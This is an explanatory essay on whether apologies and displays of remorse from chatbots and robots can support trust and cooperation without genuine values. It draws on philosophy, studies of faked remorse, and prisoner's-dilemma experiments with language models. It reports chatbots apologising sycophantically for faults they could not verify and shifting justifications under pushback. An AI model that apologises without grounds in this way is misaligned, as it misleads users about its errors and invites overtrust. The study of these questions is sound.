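# Machine displays of remorse: whether they can support trust and pro-social behaviour in place of genuine values

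## What remorse, apology and trust mean when a machine says sorry

A machine displays remorse when its words, face, voice or gestures make it appear to regret harm it did, whatever goes on inside it. Engineers program some robots to apologise for their mistakes, and chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing) often apologise without anyone scripting the words. Between people, remorse after a wrong helps to restore trust, invites correction and forgiveness, and lets both sides go on cooperating. The question is how far a display alone can have these effects when the machine may hold no values at all.

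In October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, by complaining that an answer it gave "the other day" was wrong and had cost them $130. According to *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025), Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and understood how frustrating such a loss can be. It asked what the topic had been, so that it could give the correct information "this time", and said that the user's trust was important to it.

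Copilot had no record of the advice. The complaint was the first message in a new conversation and did not mention what the advice was about, so Copilot had to ask. It could not check whether the advice was bad, or whether it had given any. If the user had invented the story, the reply would presumably have been the same.

### Regret, guilt and remorse

Regret, the broadest of these words, is the wish that one had acted otherwise, whether or not one wronged anybody. A person can regret never having taken up the saxophone, for example. Remorse is distress at having wronged someone, and a wish to repair the wrong and not repeat it. In *Cousins of Regret*, the philosopher Morton distinguishes the emotions by the point of view a person imagines when looking back. In regret, the imagined onlooker is knowledgeable and can see that another course was better. In remorse, the point of view centres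 on the victim, and in guilt it belongs to an authority who condemns. Fetterolf (2014), in *Remorse*, likewise argues that remorse is distinctively moral because it focuses on the people whom the act directly affected. Morton, however, doubts that any of these distinctions is very deep.

Psychological evidence gives that doubt some support. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt* (2008), Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 64 people on a university campus to imagine leaving a bicycle unlocked outside a bakery and returning to find it gone. Half imagined their own bicycle and half their mother's. On a scale from 0 to 5, expected regret differed little between the two groups (4.14 for their own bicycle and 4.57 for their mother's), but the wish to apologise was much stronger when the bicycle was their mother's (4.64 against 2.00).

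In a further study, 96 students recalled a real episode of either regret or guilt. Guilt was about harm to somebody else in 42 of 48 cases, while regret split 30 to 18 between harm to others and harm to oneself. Regret over hurting another person came with as strong an urge to apologise as guilt did (4.33 and 4.12), while regret over hurting oneself came with very little (1.17). So the urge to apologise seems to depend more on whether somebody else was hurt than on whether people call the feeling regret or guilt. These are small samples of students, and the questions were about guilt, not remorse. Still, the result fits the idea that remorse is something close to regret over harming another person.

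Judges also have to distinguish regret for harm to oneself from remorse for harm to others. Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts*, cites a defendant who told the court that he regretted "getting in the situation that I got in" and wanted to return to his family. The appeal court interpreted this as regret for what he had done to himself. A machine's "I regret the error" is at least as ambiguous, since it could express either a wish that the conversation had gone better or concern for the person who lost money.

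### Apologies, excuses, justifications and denials

An apology admits the deed, admits that it was wrong and accepts responsibility for it. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, takes these three admissions from an older classification of "accounts", the statements people make to explain conduct that surprises or offends. Each of the other accounts omits at least one of these admissions. An excuse admits the deed but not responsibility for it ("Mr. X told me to do so"). A justification admits the deed but insists that it was right. A denial disputes the deed itself.

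Machines produce justifications, excuses, apologies and denials. In November 2024 a user asked the DuckDuckGo chatbot, running a Llama model, for links to its sources, and it declined. When asked why, it gave a justification, saying that links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement. The user objected that this made no sense, and the chatbot then offered an excuse, attributing its refusal to its training data and instructions. In the same reply it conceded that it "shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement or neutrality" and apologised. This last part has the form of a real apology, as Magnus and colleagues, who published the exchange, partly accept. Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021) provides an example of denial. In one version of their experiment, a simulated factory robot fetched the wrong box, insisted that it was the right one, and added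 that "something else must have gone wrong".

Copilot's "I'm really sorry to hear that" is sympathy, by Kureha's test. It belongs with "I am sorry that you had a bad day", which Kureha calls a quasi-apology because the speaker accepts no responsibility. The rest of the reply is harder to classify. "This time" is a partial concession that last time went badly, and the offer "to help make things right" sounds like repair, but Copilot never states that it gave the advice or that the advice was wrong. A careful human adviser with no memory of the case might write much the same thing, and would be right to do so.

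What counts as an apology also depends on the language. Erica, a Japanese android, says "I'm sorry, I didn't hear what you said" when its speech recognition fails. A reviewer of Kureha's paper considered this only a quasi-apology. Kureha disagreed, partly because the expression clearly carries a nuance of apology in Japan.

### How much an apology can mean

At the demanding end stands what Smith, a philosopher and lawyer, calls the "categorical apology". He set it out in a 2008 book, *I Was Wrong*, and it has twelve features, which both Magnus and colleagues and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Apology* summarise. In brief:

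1. The apology gives the facts of what happened.
2. The offender accepts blame, which is more than offering sympathy.
3. The offender has standing, meaning that whoever did the wrong does the apologising.
4. The apology names each harm, and does not own up to a small one to avoid a large one.
5. It identifies the moral principles that make those harms wrong.
6. The offender shares a commitment to those principles.
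7. The offender treats the victim as a moral equal who deserves an answer.
8. The regret is categorical: the offender wishes the deed undone and no longer defends it.
9. The apology reaches the victim.
10. Reform and redress follow, including when the temptation to reoffend returns.
11. The intentions are sincere.
12. The offender feels fitting emotions, such as sorrow, guilt and sympathy.

A fluent text generator can produce much of an apology in words, including the facts, harms and principles involved. Reform and redress only become visible later, in conduct. Commitment, intention and feeling are states of the apologiser, and most of the philosophical argument about machines concerns them.

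Smith means the list as a benchmark. In *Just Apologies* (2013), he rejects the question of whether an utterance "is or is not" an apology and looks at which of an apology's possible purposes it achieves. He also complains of researchers who count every "sorry" as an apology, even "I'm sorry your grandmother passed away". His complaint matters for machines because experimenters often test a single scripted line. In Esterwood and Robert's apology condition, the robot said only "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time". A finding that apologies work or fail may therefore apply only to the line tested.

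Magnus and colleagues use the term "rote apology" for the most minimal kind, such as the recording that apologises for the delay while a caller waits for the bank. The recording mentions the delay and reaches the caller, but it has almost no other features of an apology. Researchers compare such bare formulas with explanatory apologies, which give the cause of the error, and empathic apologies, which focus on the harm to the other person.

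In the philosophy of language, Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* classifies the things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering and apologising. Someone who apologises for an act expresses regret at having done it, even if they feel none. Searle calls this regret the sincerity condition of the apology. An insincere apology is therefore still an apology, just as an insincere promise is still a promise. Searle adds that an apology takes the deed for granted. If I apologise for stepping on your toe, I am not informing you that I stepped on it. This was another problem for Copilot, which could not know whether there was any deed to take for granted.

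Kureha accepts that current robots lack regret and so fail the sincerity condition, but notes that "sincerity" is a technical term here. People often make hollow apologies, and some of them are permissible. Magnus and colleagues go further and argue that a chatbot cannot apologise at all.

Even among humans, the sincerity of an apology does not always depend on feeling. When a state or a church apologises, its representative may or may not feel contrite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sincerity of such an apology lies in what follows it, such as changed practices or compensation. Nobody has authorised a chatbot to speak for a people, as a government does, but the idea of judging an apology by its consequences is older than chatbots.

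### Trust that people report and trust that they act on

Esterwood and Robert treat trust in a machine as largely determined by how people judge its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is how good it is at the task, benevolence is whether it shows concern for the person relying on it, and integrity is whether it is honest and holds to its principles.

A trust violation is an event that lowers trust. A competence violation is a failure of skill, and an integrity violation is a breach of honesty or principle. Wrong advice that costs $130 looks like a competence violation. The DuckDuckGo chatbot's talk of copyright looks more like an integrity violation, because the chatbot withdrew its reasons as soon as the user pushed back. Trust repair is any attempt to restore trust, whether by apology, denial, explanation, promise or compensation.

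How researchers measure trust greatly affects what their results mean. Esterwood and Robert had each participant inspect ten boxes that a simulated robot fetched, three of them wrong, and approve or reject each one. Participants then rated the robot on nine questionnaire items, and the published results are those ratings. They measure the trust people report rather than the trust people act on, which appears in what they put at risk, such as when they follow advice with their own money. The approvals would not have measured this well either, because a screen showed participants the correct serial number and they could check each box against it.

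People's trust in a machine may not match how much they rely on it. Someone may rate a polite chatbot as kind and honest and still look everything up, or think poorly of it and rely on it anyway because it is quick. Relying on a machine more than its performance warrants is called overtrust. An apology that increases reliance without reducing errors pushes people towards overtrust.

### The prisoner's dilemma

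Many of the experiments on cooperation use a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, neither knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, the points are as follows (yours first, then the other player's):

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

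If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is the better choice either way. The other player can reason the same way, and you both end up with 1 point when you could each have had 3.

If the game lasts many rounds, however, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Steady cooperation earns each player 3 points a round. If one player defects and the two then take turns exploiting each other, each averages 2.5 points (5 in one round, 0 in the next), and if both stop cooperating, each earns 1. Both players therefore gain by ending retaliation early, and an apology might help them do so.

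However, an apology does not change the payoffs in the table. Unless something else backs it up, it is cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and is not bound by. It can only work by changing what the injured player expects or cares about. Changing expectations helps only if there are later rounds, because in a single round defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the player expects.

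Points may not motivate a machine player. Experimenters often just program its moves. Outside the laboratory, the gains from its defecting may go to the company that runs it.

### Genuine values, without settling consciousness

Genuine values here are stable dispositions that guide conduct across situations, including when nobody is watching. Smith warns that an offender who thinks an act wrong only because it is illegal lacks internal motivation and may reoffend when unlikely to be caught. One can look for genuine values in a machine by checking whether it behaves the same whether or not it has signs that someone is monitoring it, and whether it stays honest when honesty will annoy the user or when it faces a kind of task its makers did not foresee.

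This definition leaves open whether the machine feels anything. Remorse includes distress, so a machine could have genuine values without feeling remorse.

The definition requires a disposition to stay steady across many kinds of situation, despite pressures against it. It therefore excludes a door lock, which some might offer as evidence that the definition is too generous, because a lock's disposition is very stable but it only ever meets one kind of situation. A more serious worry is that good conduct may have the wrong source. Magnus and colleagues observe that a chatbot that happens to do better after apologising has not thereby shown a change of heart. One improvement does prove little, since it might be luck.

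Morton imagines a calculating psychopath who understands intellectually that he should not have done what he did, but feels no shame. Such a man could write a flawless apology. If he then kept to it for the rest of his life, whether or not anyone was watching, he would have values in the sense above, yet many people would say something was missing. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether the missing thing matters for trust, or only for whether we should call what he has remorse.

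### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that a machine's display of remorse can support trust may mean that **the display changes what people do**. They come back to the machine, act on its next answer, or forgive it. This could be true even if there is nothing behind the display. Smith concedes, in a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *I Was Wrong*, that even deceptive apologies "serve important social functions". Testing the claim means studying people, preferably by observing their behaviour as well as collecting their questionnaire answers.

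It may also mean that **the display is good evidence about the machine**, such as evidence that it made a mistake or that the mistake was serious. To be good evidence, the display has to vary with the facts. Suppose a chatbot apologises in 95 out of 100 cases when it was wrong, and in 90 out of 100 when it was right but the user complained anyway. Someone who thought the chance of an error was 50% before the apology should put it at 95/185, or about 51%, afterwards, so they have learned almost nothing from it. If the chatbot apologised in only 5 of the 100 cases where it was right, an apology would raise the chance to 95%.

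Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or placate the user at the expense of accuracy, narrows the gap between how often the model apologises when it has made a mistake and how often it does so when it hasn't. Magnus and colleagues accept that users could learn something from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

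Or it may mean that **the machine behaves better after the display**. This is a separate question from whether the apology is good evidence of fault. A company's chatbot may apologise to everyone who grumbles, which makes its apologies worthless as evidence, while the company promptly repairs every fault. Another machine may apologise only when it is at fault, yet repeat the fault the next morning. In the Copilot case, we would need to find out whether the next person to ask the same question got a better answer.

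## The view that a convincing display is enough

People cannot directly observe another person's remorse. When a friend apologises for breaking a promise, you decide whether to forgive them based on their face, voice, words and later actions. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people's moral dealings with one another depend on such appearances, and that the right appearances might therefore be good enough in a machine too.

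Coeckelbergh reaches this view from a worry about machines without emotions. Many philosophers think that emotions are part of moral judgement, because someone who feels pity or guilt has already noticed that another person matters. Current robots have no feelings, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a future robot did. Engineers could give a robot moral rules instead, but Coeckelbergh compares a robot that only follows rules to a psychopath, who may know the rules without caring about the people they protect. He considers such robots dangerous, and in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) he gives the example of autonomous military robots.

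His alternative is a "quasi-moral" robot, which learns to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He thinks this is less troubling than it sounds, because human morality also relies on such appearances. He had already stressed in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) how artificial agents appear and perform, rather than what goes on inside them.

On this view, a robot's emotional response should be appropriate to the situation, whether or not it is authentic. Coeckelbergh doesn't think anyone can write down in advance what counts as appropriate, so people and robots will have to learn it. Presumably a robot nurse that spilled some water should sound mildly sorry, and one that handed out the wrong pills should sound alarmed and fetch a doctor. By this standard, Copilot's sympathetic reply about the lost $130 was fairly good.

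### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, defends a related position that he calls ethical behaviourism. His subject is moral status, meaning whether we have duties towards robots. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a robot is roughly "performatively equivalent" to a being that most people agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
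2. Robots can be roughly equivalent to such beings in this way.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

A robot is performatively equivalent to a dog, for example, if it consistently behaves like a dog in the ways that make us think we owe dogs something. The equivalence only has to be rough, because no two people behave identically either.

Danaher argues that we know about others' inner states only through their behaviour, though he does not deny that those states exist or that they are what ultimately matters. Cruelty to animals may be wrong because animals feel pain, but we only know that an animal feels pain because it yelps and recoils. He argues that brain scans depend on behaviour too, since neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner how they feel. He also asks readers to imagine learning that their spouse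 of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. If the spouse is as loving and supportive as ever, he argues, it would be cruel to withdraw the moral status they had the day before.

An ethical behaviourist can extend this argument to remorse and say that if a machine consistently behaves as remorseful people do, we have the same grounds for calling it remorseful as we ever have with a person.

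However, one part of Danaher's case does not apply to trust. He is inclined to set a low bar for moral status, because wrongly excluding a being that deserves concern is worse than wrongly including one that does not. With trust, wrongly accepting a machine's remorse is the greater risk, because someone who does so will go on relying on the machine and may lose another $130. It would be coherent to need little evidence before being kind to robots but much more before believing their apologies.

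The word "consistently" is also important. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. The next day you see the friend running up and down the street, and you learn that nobody else heard about any pain. The friend's behaviour alone now gives you good reason to think the limp was fake. If the friend had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have no grounds for doubt.

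Remorse involves many kinds of behaviour, so a single apology does not amount to a pattern of remorse. Bronnimann (2020), in *Remorse in Parole Hearings*, uses a list of characteristics of remorse drawn up by a psychologist and a legal scholar, Proeve and Tudor, which includes having acted in some way on the desire to atone. A machine that consistently behaved as if it felt remorse would have to admit its mistakes to people who had not noticed them as well as to those who complained. It would also have to refuse blame when it had done nothing wrong, repair what it could, and avoid making the same mistake again.

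Danaher also counts the observable workings of the brain as "behaviour". For a chatbot, the equivalent would presumably include what it has stored and how it arrives at its replies. Copilot looks much worse by this standard than by Coeckelbergh's, because it had no record of the advice it seemed to regret.

Another objection, which Danaher attributes to the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, is that as long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by its design and programming, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that evolution and selective breeding also shape animals and people, and that a genetically engineered baby would have the same moral status as any other.

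That reply is good if the question is whether a being's origins lower its status, but weaker if the question is why the machine said sorry. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique of the theory, argues that the theory's strongest version relies on inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever best accounts for what we observe. When a phone line apologises for the wait, the best explanation is that somebody recorded the message, and remorse adds nothing to it. A machine that owned up and made amends in situations its makers had never considered would be harder to explain this way. The inference to remorse can therefore succeed for some machines, but a polite sentence alone is not enough evidence for it.

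### People respond to machines, and tolerate empty apologies

The case for displays rests on empirical research as well as philosophers' arguments. Reeves and Nass showed in the 1990s that people treat computers much as they treat other people, and researchers have since found the same tendency with robots. In the studies Kureha lists, people are shy about changing clothes in front of a robot and cheat less when one is present. They will keep a secret when some robots ask them to, and they hesitate to switch off a robot that begs for its life.

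People respond socially to robots even though most say, when researchers ask them, that robots have no emotions and are not alive. Some philosophers explain this as a kind of make-believe. It is therefore plausible that a machine's display of remorse could change what people do even when they know the machine feels none.

People also tolerate many insincere apologies from each other. At the Beijing Olympics, the Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologised after officials disqualified her over her suit, and the public debated whether she needed to. Some businesses supply agents who apologise, for a fee, for things their clients did. Kureha argues that it is unfair to demand a purity from robots that we do not demand from humans. But he doesn't consider the human practice a good model, and he warns that robots that apologise when no apology is due may entrench a bad habit.

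Some writers propose giving robots the job of handling complaints and apologising, which can exhaust the people who do it now. Handling complaints is a standard example of what sociologists call "emotional labour", a term Kureha takes from Hochschild for work that requires people to control their own emotions.

One of the better arguments for the display seems to come from customer service. The employee who takes a call about a lost parcel usually did not lose it, and after forty such calls may feel little except tired. The customer would not have heard remorse from whoever was at fault anyway. If a machine can say the same words and arrange the same refund, the customer loses very little and the employee gets shouted at much less.

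Some customers would disagree. Kureha describes a Japanese comic in which a man shouts at a humanoid complaints handler that no program's apology can be sincere, and demands to speak to a human. In the story this is prejudice, because the humanoids are as intelligent as people and have equal rights, but Kureha thinks the complaint may be persuasive when aimed at today's robots.

### People who fake remorse

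The obvious objection is that some people can display remorse without feeling it, and we don't usually consider them trustworthy. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Cleckley described psychopaths as emotionally shallow but able to understand emotions well enough to mimic them.

This is especially awkward for Coeckelbergh, who wanted robots to appear to have emotions so that they would not resemble psychopaths. A robot that follows rules without feeling is closer to Cleckley's description of a psychopath if it has also learned to look sorry. Coeckelbergh could reply that a psychopath fakes remorse to get something, whereas a robot does not intend to deceive anyone. But the company that operates the robot may want something, such as to keep customers from cancelling.

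In *The Mask of Sanity Revisited*, Book, Methot and colleagues (2015) filmed 45 male students telling true stories about their own misdeeds while pretending to feel remorse, and offered them lottery tickets for doing it well. Another 72 students rated how genuine the remorse looked, without knowing that all of it was fake. The men's overall psychopathy scores had almost no correlation with the ratings they received (−0.01).

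The researchers did find a relation when they separated two groups of traits. Among men with similar levels of impulsive and self-centred traits, those who scored higher on the questionnaire's measures of social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress were more convincing (a correlation of 0.42). But part of this finding may simply be that confident people do well on camera.

Book and colleagues showed 70 students four videos of violent offenders feigning remorse. The students found the two men who scored high on manipulativeness and lack of feeling clearly more genuine than the other two. But the study had only one man for each combination of traits, so the difference could be due to almost anything about those four men.

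The average fake was not especially good. Ratings were slightly below the midpoint for both groups, averaging 5.14 on a scale from 1 to 10 (midpoint 5.5) for the students and 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7 (midpoint 4) for the offenders. Book and colleagues mistakenly describe both averages as above the midpoint. Nobody in the videos was really sorry, so we cannot tell from these ratings whether viewers would have rated real remorse any higher.

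The results of a larger study by Brazil and colleagues are consistent with those from the offender videos. According to PsyPost's *Men with psychopathic tendencies are better at faking remorse, study finds* (2021), the researchers recruited 1,060 students to watch men's videotaped stories and rate how genuine and trustworthy the men seemed. The researchers found that men with psychopathic tendencies were better at faking remorse.

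Close analysis may pick up some differences between real and faked remorse. Ten Brinke and her colleagues coded videos of 31 students at a Canadian university, frame by frame. When the students faked remorse, they showed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more as they spoke. But these are average differences in a small group, and parole boards don't analyze remorse frame by frame. Bronnimann cites a 2016 review by the legal scholar Bandes, who knew of no facial or bodily sign that can identify remorse.

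Observers' beliefs about a display of emotion affect how they respond, even when those beliefs are wrong. *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image* reports that viewers who thought a crying person was faking were less willing to have that person as a friend, colleague or babysitter, even if the tears were genuine. Conversely, *The honesty behind tears* cites experiments in which photographs with digitally added tears motivated people to help. A display can therefore win sympathy without any real distress behind it.

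### Parole, and what happens afterwards

Bronnimann explains that parole boards consider remorse largely because they expect remorseful prisoners to commit fewer new crimes. The evidence for this is inconclusive, and a 1988 study of offenders after probation found no statistically significant link between expressing remorse and reoffending.

Studies of psychopathy and parole are not good evidence that faked remorse gets people released. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) examined the files of 310 Canadian offenders and found that those with psychopathy were 2.5 times as likely to succeed when they applied for conditional release. But *Psychopathy and sexual aggression management implications* found no relation between interpersonal and emotional psychopathic traits and parole boards'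 decisions in a sample of 207 sex offenders in Massachusetts. Both studies compare decisions with personality traits, and a man may impress a board for reasons other than his remorse.

The objection holds even without the parole evidence if some people can fake remorse convincingly, and the experiments make that very likely. So if "behaviour" means the display itself, a convincing display cannot be enough.

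Danaher can answer that later behaviour counts too. We can find out whether someone is faking remorse by watching what he does next, without access to his inner life. This answer implies that Morton's calculating psychopath would count as remorseful for all practical purposes if he never reoffended, which Danaher would probably accept.

It also matters where behaviour is observed. An earlier study by Seto and Barbaree found that sex offenders who scored high on psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were almost four times as likely as others to commit a serious new offence. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer, with better police data, and found that psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but good behaviour in treatment predicted neither more nor less of it. Men in treatment know that they are being assessed, so good conduct there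 may show little about what they will do after release. To count as consistent, behaviour therefore has to hold up in situations where looking sorry brings no benefit.

So the view still holds, but in a weaker form in which the display matters much less. The economist Robert Frank, whose theory Book and colleagues set out to test, treats emotions such as remorse as commitments. Remorse is unpleasant, so people who feel it tend to avoid repeating what caused it, and showing it lets others know this in advance. A display is useful mainly because it comes before the conduct, so if we have to wait for the conduct anyway, we lose most of that advantage.

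Testers could find out quickly whether a chatbot is likely to repeat a mistake. They can put it back into roughly the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a parolee, and they can include conversations that give it no sign of a test. A good record in such tests would be an equally good reason to trust the chatbot after a mistake whether or not it had apologised.

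## The view that a machine cannot apologise

Someone could trust a chatbot because it does well in tests and still deny that it has ever apologised for anything. Magnus and colleagues argue that no current chatbot has ever apologised, and that even a chatbot's most elaborate apology counts for no more than a bank's recorded apology for a delay.

They know of no scholar who defends the opposite view, but they argue the point because most users have never thought about it and a chatbot's words fit the occasion much better than a recording does. For example, a user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, and it described a "tall, lean man". When the user asked why it assumed that the surgeon was a man, Gemini blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised for perpetuating a stereotype, much as a thoughtful person might have done.

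Smith's twelve features cannot settle whether a machine can apologise, because most human apologies also lack some of them. Magnus and colleagues therefore look for features that even an ordinary apology needs and chatbots lack.

### An apology is an act

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot could have all the beliefs it needs to state facts and still lack the agency and social standing to apologise. J. L. Austin, who introduced the idea of performative utterances, considered "I apologise" a clear example. A performative utterance makes something happen instead of reporting something that would be true anyway. When an umpire calls a player out, the player is out because the umpire said so. If a spectator shouts "out", nothing happens, because spectators have no standing to make the call.

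This does not by itself rule machines out, because people can give a machine standing to do some things. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses a case in which a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines. The department stands behind the fines, so drivers have to pay them. A shop could stand behind its chatbot's apologies in the same way, but then the shop would be apologising and the chatbot would only be delivering the message.

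Williams and Bayne add that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody behind it in this sense, because no person decides what it will say in a given chat. Microsoft presumably never decided to apologise to the user who complained to Copilot about losing $130.

### Beliefs about oneself

To apologise for bad advice, I have to believe that I gave it, not just that somebody did. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots can have such first-person beliefs. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, and you don't start claiming to be angry yourself. They argue that chatbots produce the word "I" because their training text is full of people using it, and that echoing other people's first-person sentences does not give anyone first-person beliefs.

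In an earlier draft, Magnus and colleagues called it "implausible" that chatbots could have such beliefs, but in the published paper they write only that it is "difficult to see" how chatbots could. The softer wording seems right, because children also learn the word "I" from other people's sentences, and where a speaker learned the word does not settle what they can do with it.

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots probably have something similar to beliefs. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who examined two models from the Llama family and found patterns of internal activity that varied with whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

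Williams and Bayne also see hints of something like intentions. Other researchers found compact internal states that stand for a task, such as translating from English into Spanish. They could start or interrupt the task by intervening on these states.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparing them to toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has done more than make a noise, but has not quite asserted that she went to the zoo. On this view, a speaker acquires the abilities behind assertion gradually. Some philosophers disagree and hold that asserting and promising are all or nothing.

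Williams and Bayne do not extend the idea to apologies, and they note that a chatbot able to assert might still be unable to perform other speech acts. One could still argue that a chatbot might be halfway to apologising, as a two-year-old perhaps is when she says "sorry" because her father told her to. But the Llama experiments are about whether statements are true, and a model could keep track of that without having any belief of the form "I did this, and it was wrong".

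### Commitment to doing better

When you accept an apology, you treat the other person as accountable and able to keep a commitment. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots are the wrong kind of agent for this because they have no beliefs or intentions and, even if they did, could not make plans or sustain a long relationship. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes the window.

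Part of this is already out of date, as they half acknowledge. They note that better versions let earlier chats guide later ones, although free versions did not at the time and users may turn this off for privacy. Planning has changed too. Fisher's *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* describes AI agents that work out how to do a task and finish it on their own. An agent that works on one project for several days has to stick to a plan in some sense, or it would never finish.

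Suppose Copilot had kept a record of its chats. It could have looked up the advice, found the mistake, apologised, and saved an instruction to check such figures twice in future. The objection that doing better is not a change of heart is strong if the chatbot just happens to improve, but weaker if the saved instruction causes the improvement.

Still, such an instruction might apply only to one user's account, so the next user could get the same bad advice. A person who had reformed would no longer give it to anyone.

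A reviewer of Kureha's paper made a similar proposal for robots, in which the robot would send its developers an error report whenever it apologised. Kureha replies that the person hearing the apology cannot tell whether anyone will correct the error. A human who apologises usually at least commits to putting things right.

Engineers can add memory and planning to a robot, but accountability is harder to add. Kureha lists reasons why most philosophers think that current robots cannot be responsible for what they do. Robots do not have relationships with us as persons, and it is doubtful that a robot executing a program controls its behaviour in the relevant sense. Nobody can punish a robot, because it cannot suffer. Daniel Dennett argued that a responsible machine must have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, which he thought a future machine might have. A better memory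 might help a little with Dennett's requirement, but it would not enable a robot to suffer.

Others think good conduct matters more than moral agency. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Oluwaseun Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy there, accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but points out that children learn to behave honestly by copying adults before they are fully formed moral agents. A chatbot might learn to admit its mistakes in the same way. Magnus and colleagues would probably welcome this behaviour but still refuse to call it an apology.

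### Apologies without grounds

Magnus and colleagues also complain that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, justified or not. A person who did this might only want to smooth things over. This could show politeness or deference, but it would have no real value as an apology.

The subtitle of Magnus and colleagues' paper is "Beyond bullshit". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements that people make without caring whether they are true. Magnus and colleagues admit that this definition does not strictly fit apologies, which are neither true nor false. But an apology reflects a record of who wronged whom. A person can apologise without caring whether that record is accurate, and Copilot apologised without having any record.

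Newer models differ greatly in this respect. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired each of four models with a copy of itself. They told both copies how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just gone and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. In some cases the model had defected while its partner cooperated, so it had something to apologise for, and in others the roles were reversed.

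In one version of the experiment, the models also saw what had supposedly happened in the previous round. Gemini 3.1 Pro then apologised 97 percentage points more often after its own defection than after its partner's, so it apologised at least 97% of the time when it was at fault and at most 3% of the time when its partner was. The gap was 95 points for GPT-5.5 but only 14 for Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral Large 3 apologised 11 points more often when its partner had exploited it. When it saw no history, it apologised every time in both situations.

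If exactly one player had defected, an apology from Gemini would be almost conclusive evidence of which one, while an apology from Mistral would be almost no help. Claude's apologies depended partly on who had apologised in the previous round. After defecting, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both players had apologised in that round, but in only 23% if it alone had.

These results are also relevant to the argument about first-person beliefs. The models had to respond differently to "you chose Option A" and "your opponent chose Option A", and GPT-5.5 and Gemini did so reliably. They therefore did more than echo the word "I", though this does not prove that they believe anything about themselves.

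The test was easy in one way, though, because the researchers told the models exactly who had done what, and nobody made a false accusation. Some models can evidently distinguish their own wrongs from other people's when given the facts. The test did not show whether they would refuse to apologise to an angry user who was mistaken, which is the situation Magnus and colleagues have in mind.

Groundless apologies are therefore a technical fault, like missing memory, and some developers seem to have made a lot of progress in fixing it. Even if every developer fixed both faults, Magnus and colleagues would still say that a chatbot cannot apologise, because it is not accountable and has no change of heart to express. Benchmark scores are unlikely to settle that part of their argument, because it is about moral agency.

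### Could users just pretend?

Perhaps users don't need a real apology if they can pretend that the chatbot has given them one. This defence comes from work on assertion. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) starts from the puzzle that someone can learn the capital of Burkina Faso by asking Siri, even though on most theories of language a chatbot's output means nothing, partly because the program does not intend to communicate.

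Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. He takes the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who calls the real objects in such games props. The text on the screen is a prop in a game about a conversation, just as a doll is in a game about a baby.

Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It mostly repeated what people typed and asked how that made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that people like her were deluded. Mallory doubts this, because if she had believed the machine had a mind, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. She was typing about personal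 matters and wanted privacy.

People play such games for different reasons. A child who pretends that a couch is a fire engine is interested in the fire engine, and could use a bathtub instead. Magnus and colleagues contrast this with a friend telling you to find Orion's belt and look up from there. You both pretend that there is a hunter in the sky, probably without noticing, because it helps you find a real part of the sky. In the same way, you can pretend that Siri is telling you something and learn a real fact about Burkina Faso.

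Magnus and colleagues accept this account of assertions, at least for the sake of argument, but deny that it works for apologies. A user who pretends that Copilot is sorry learns nothing about what happened to the $130. They imagine a character in a computer game who apologises for forgetting your real birthday. You could play along, but it is hard to see what you would gain outside the game.

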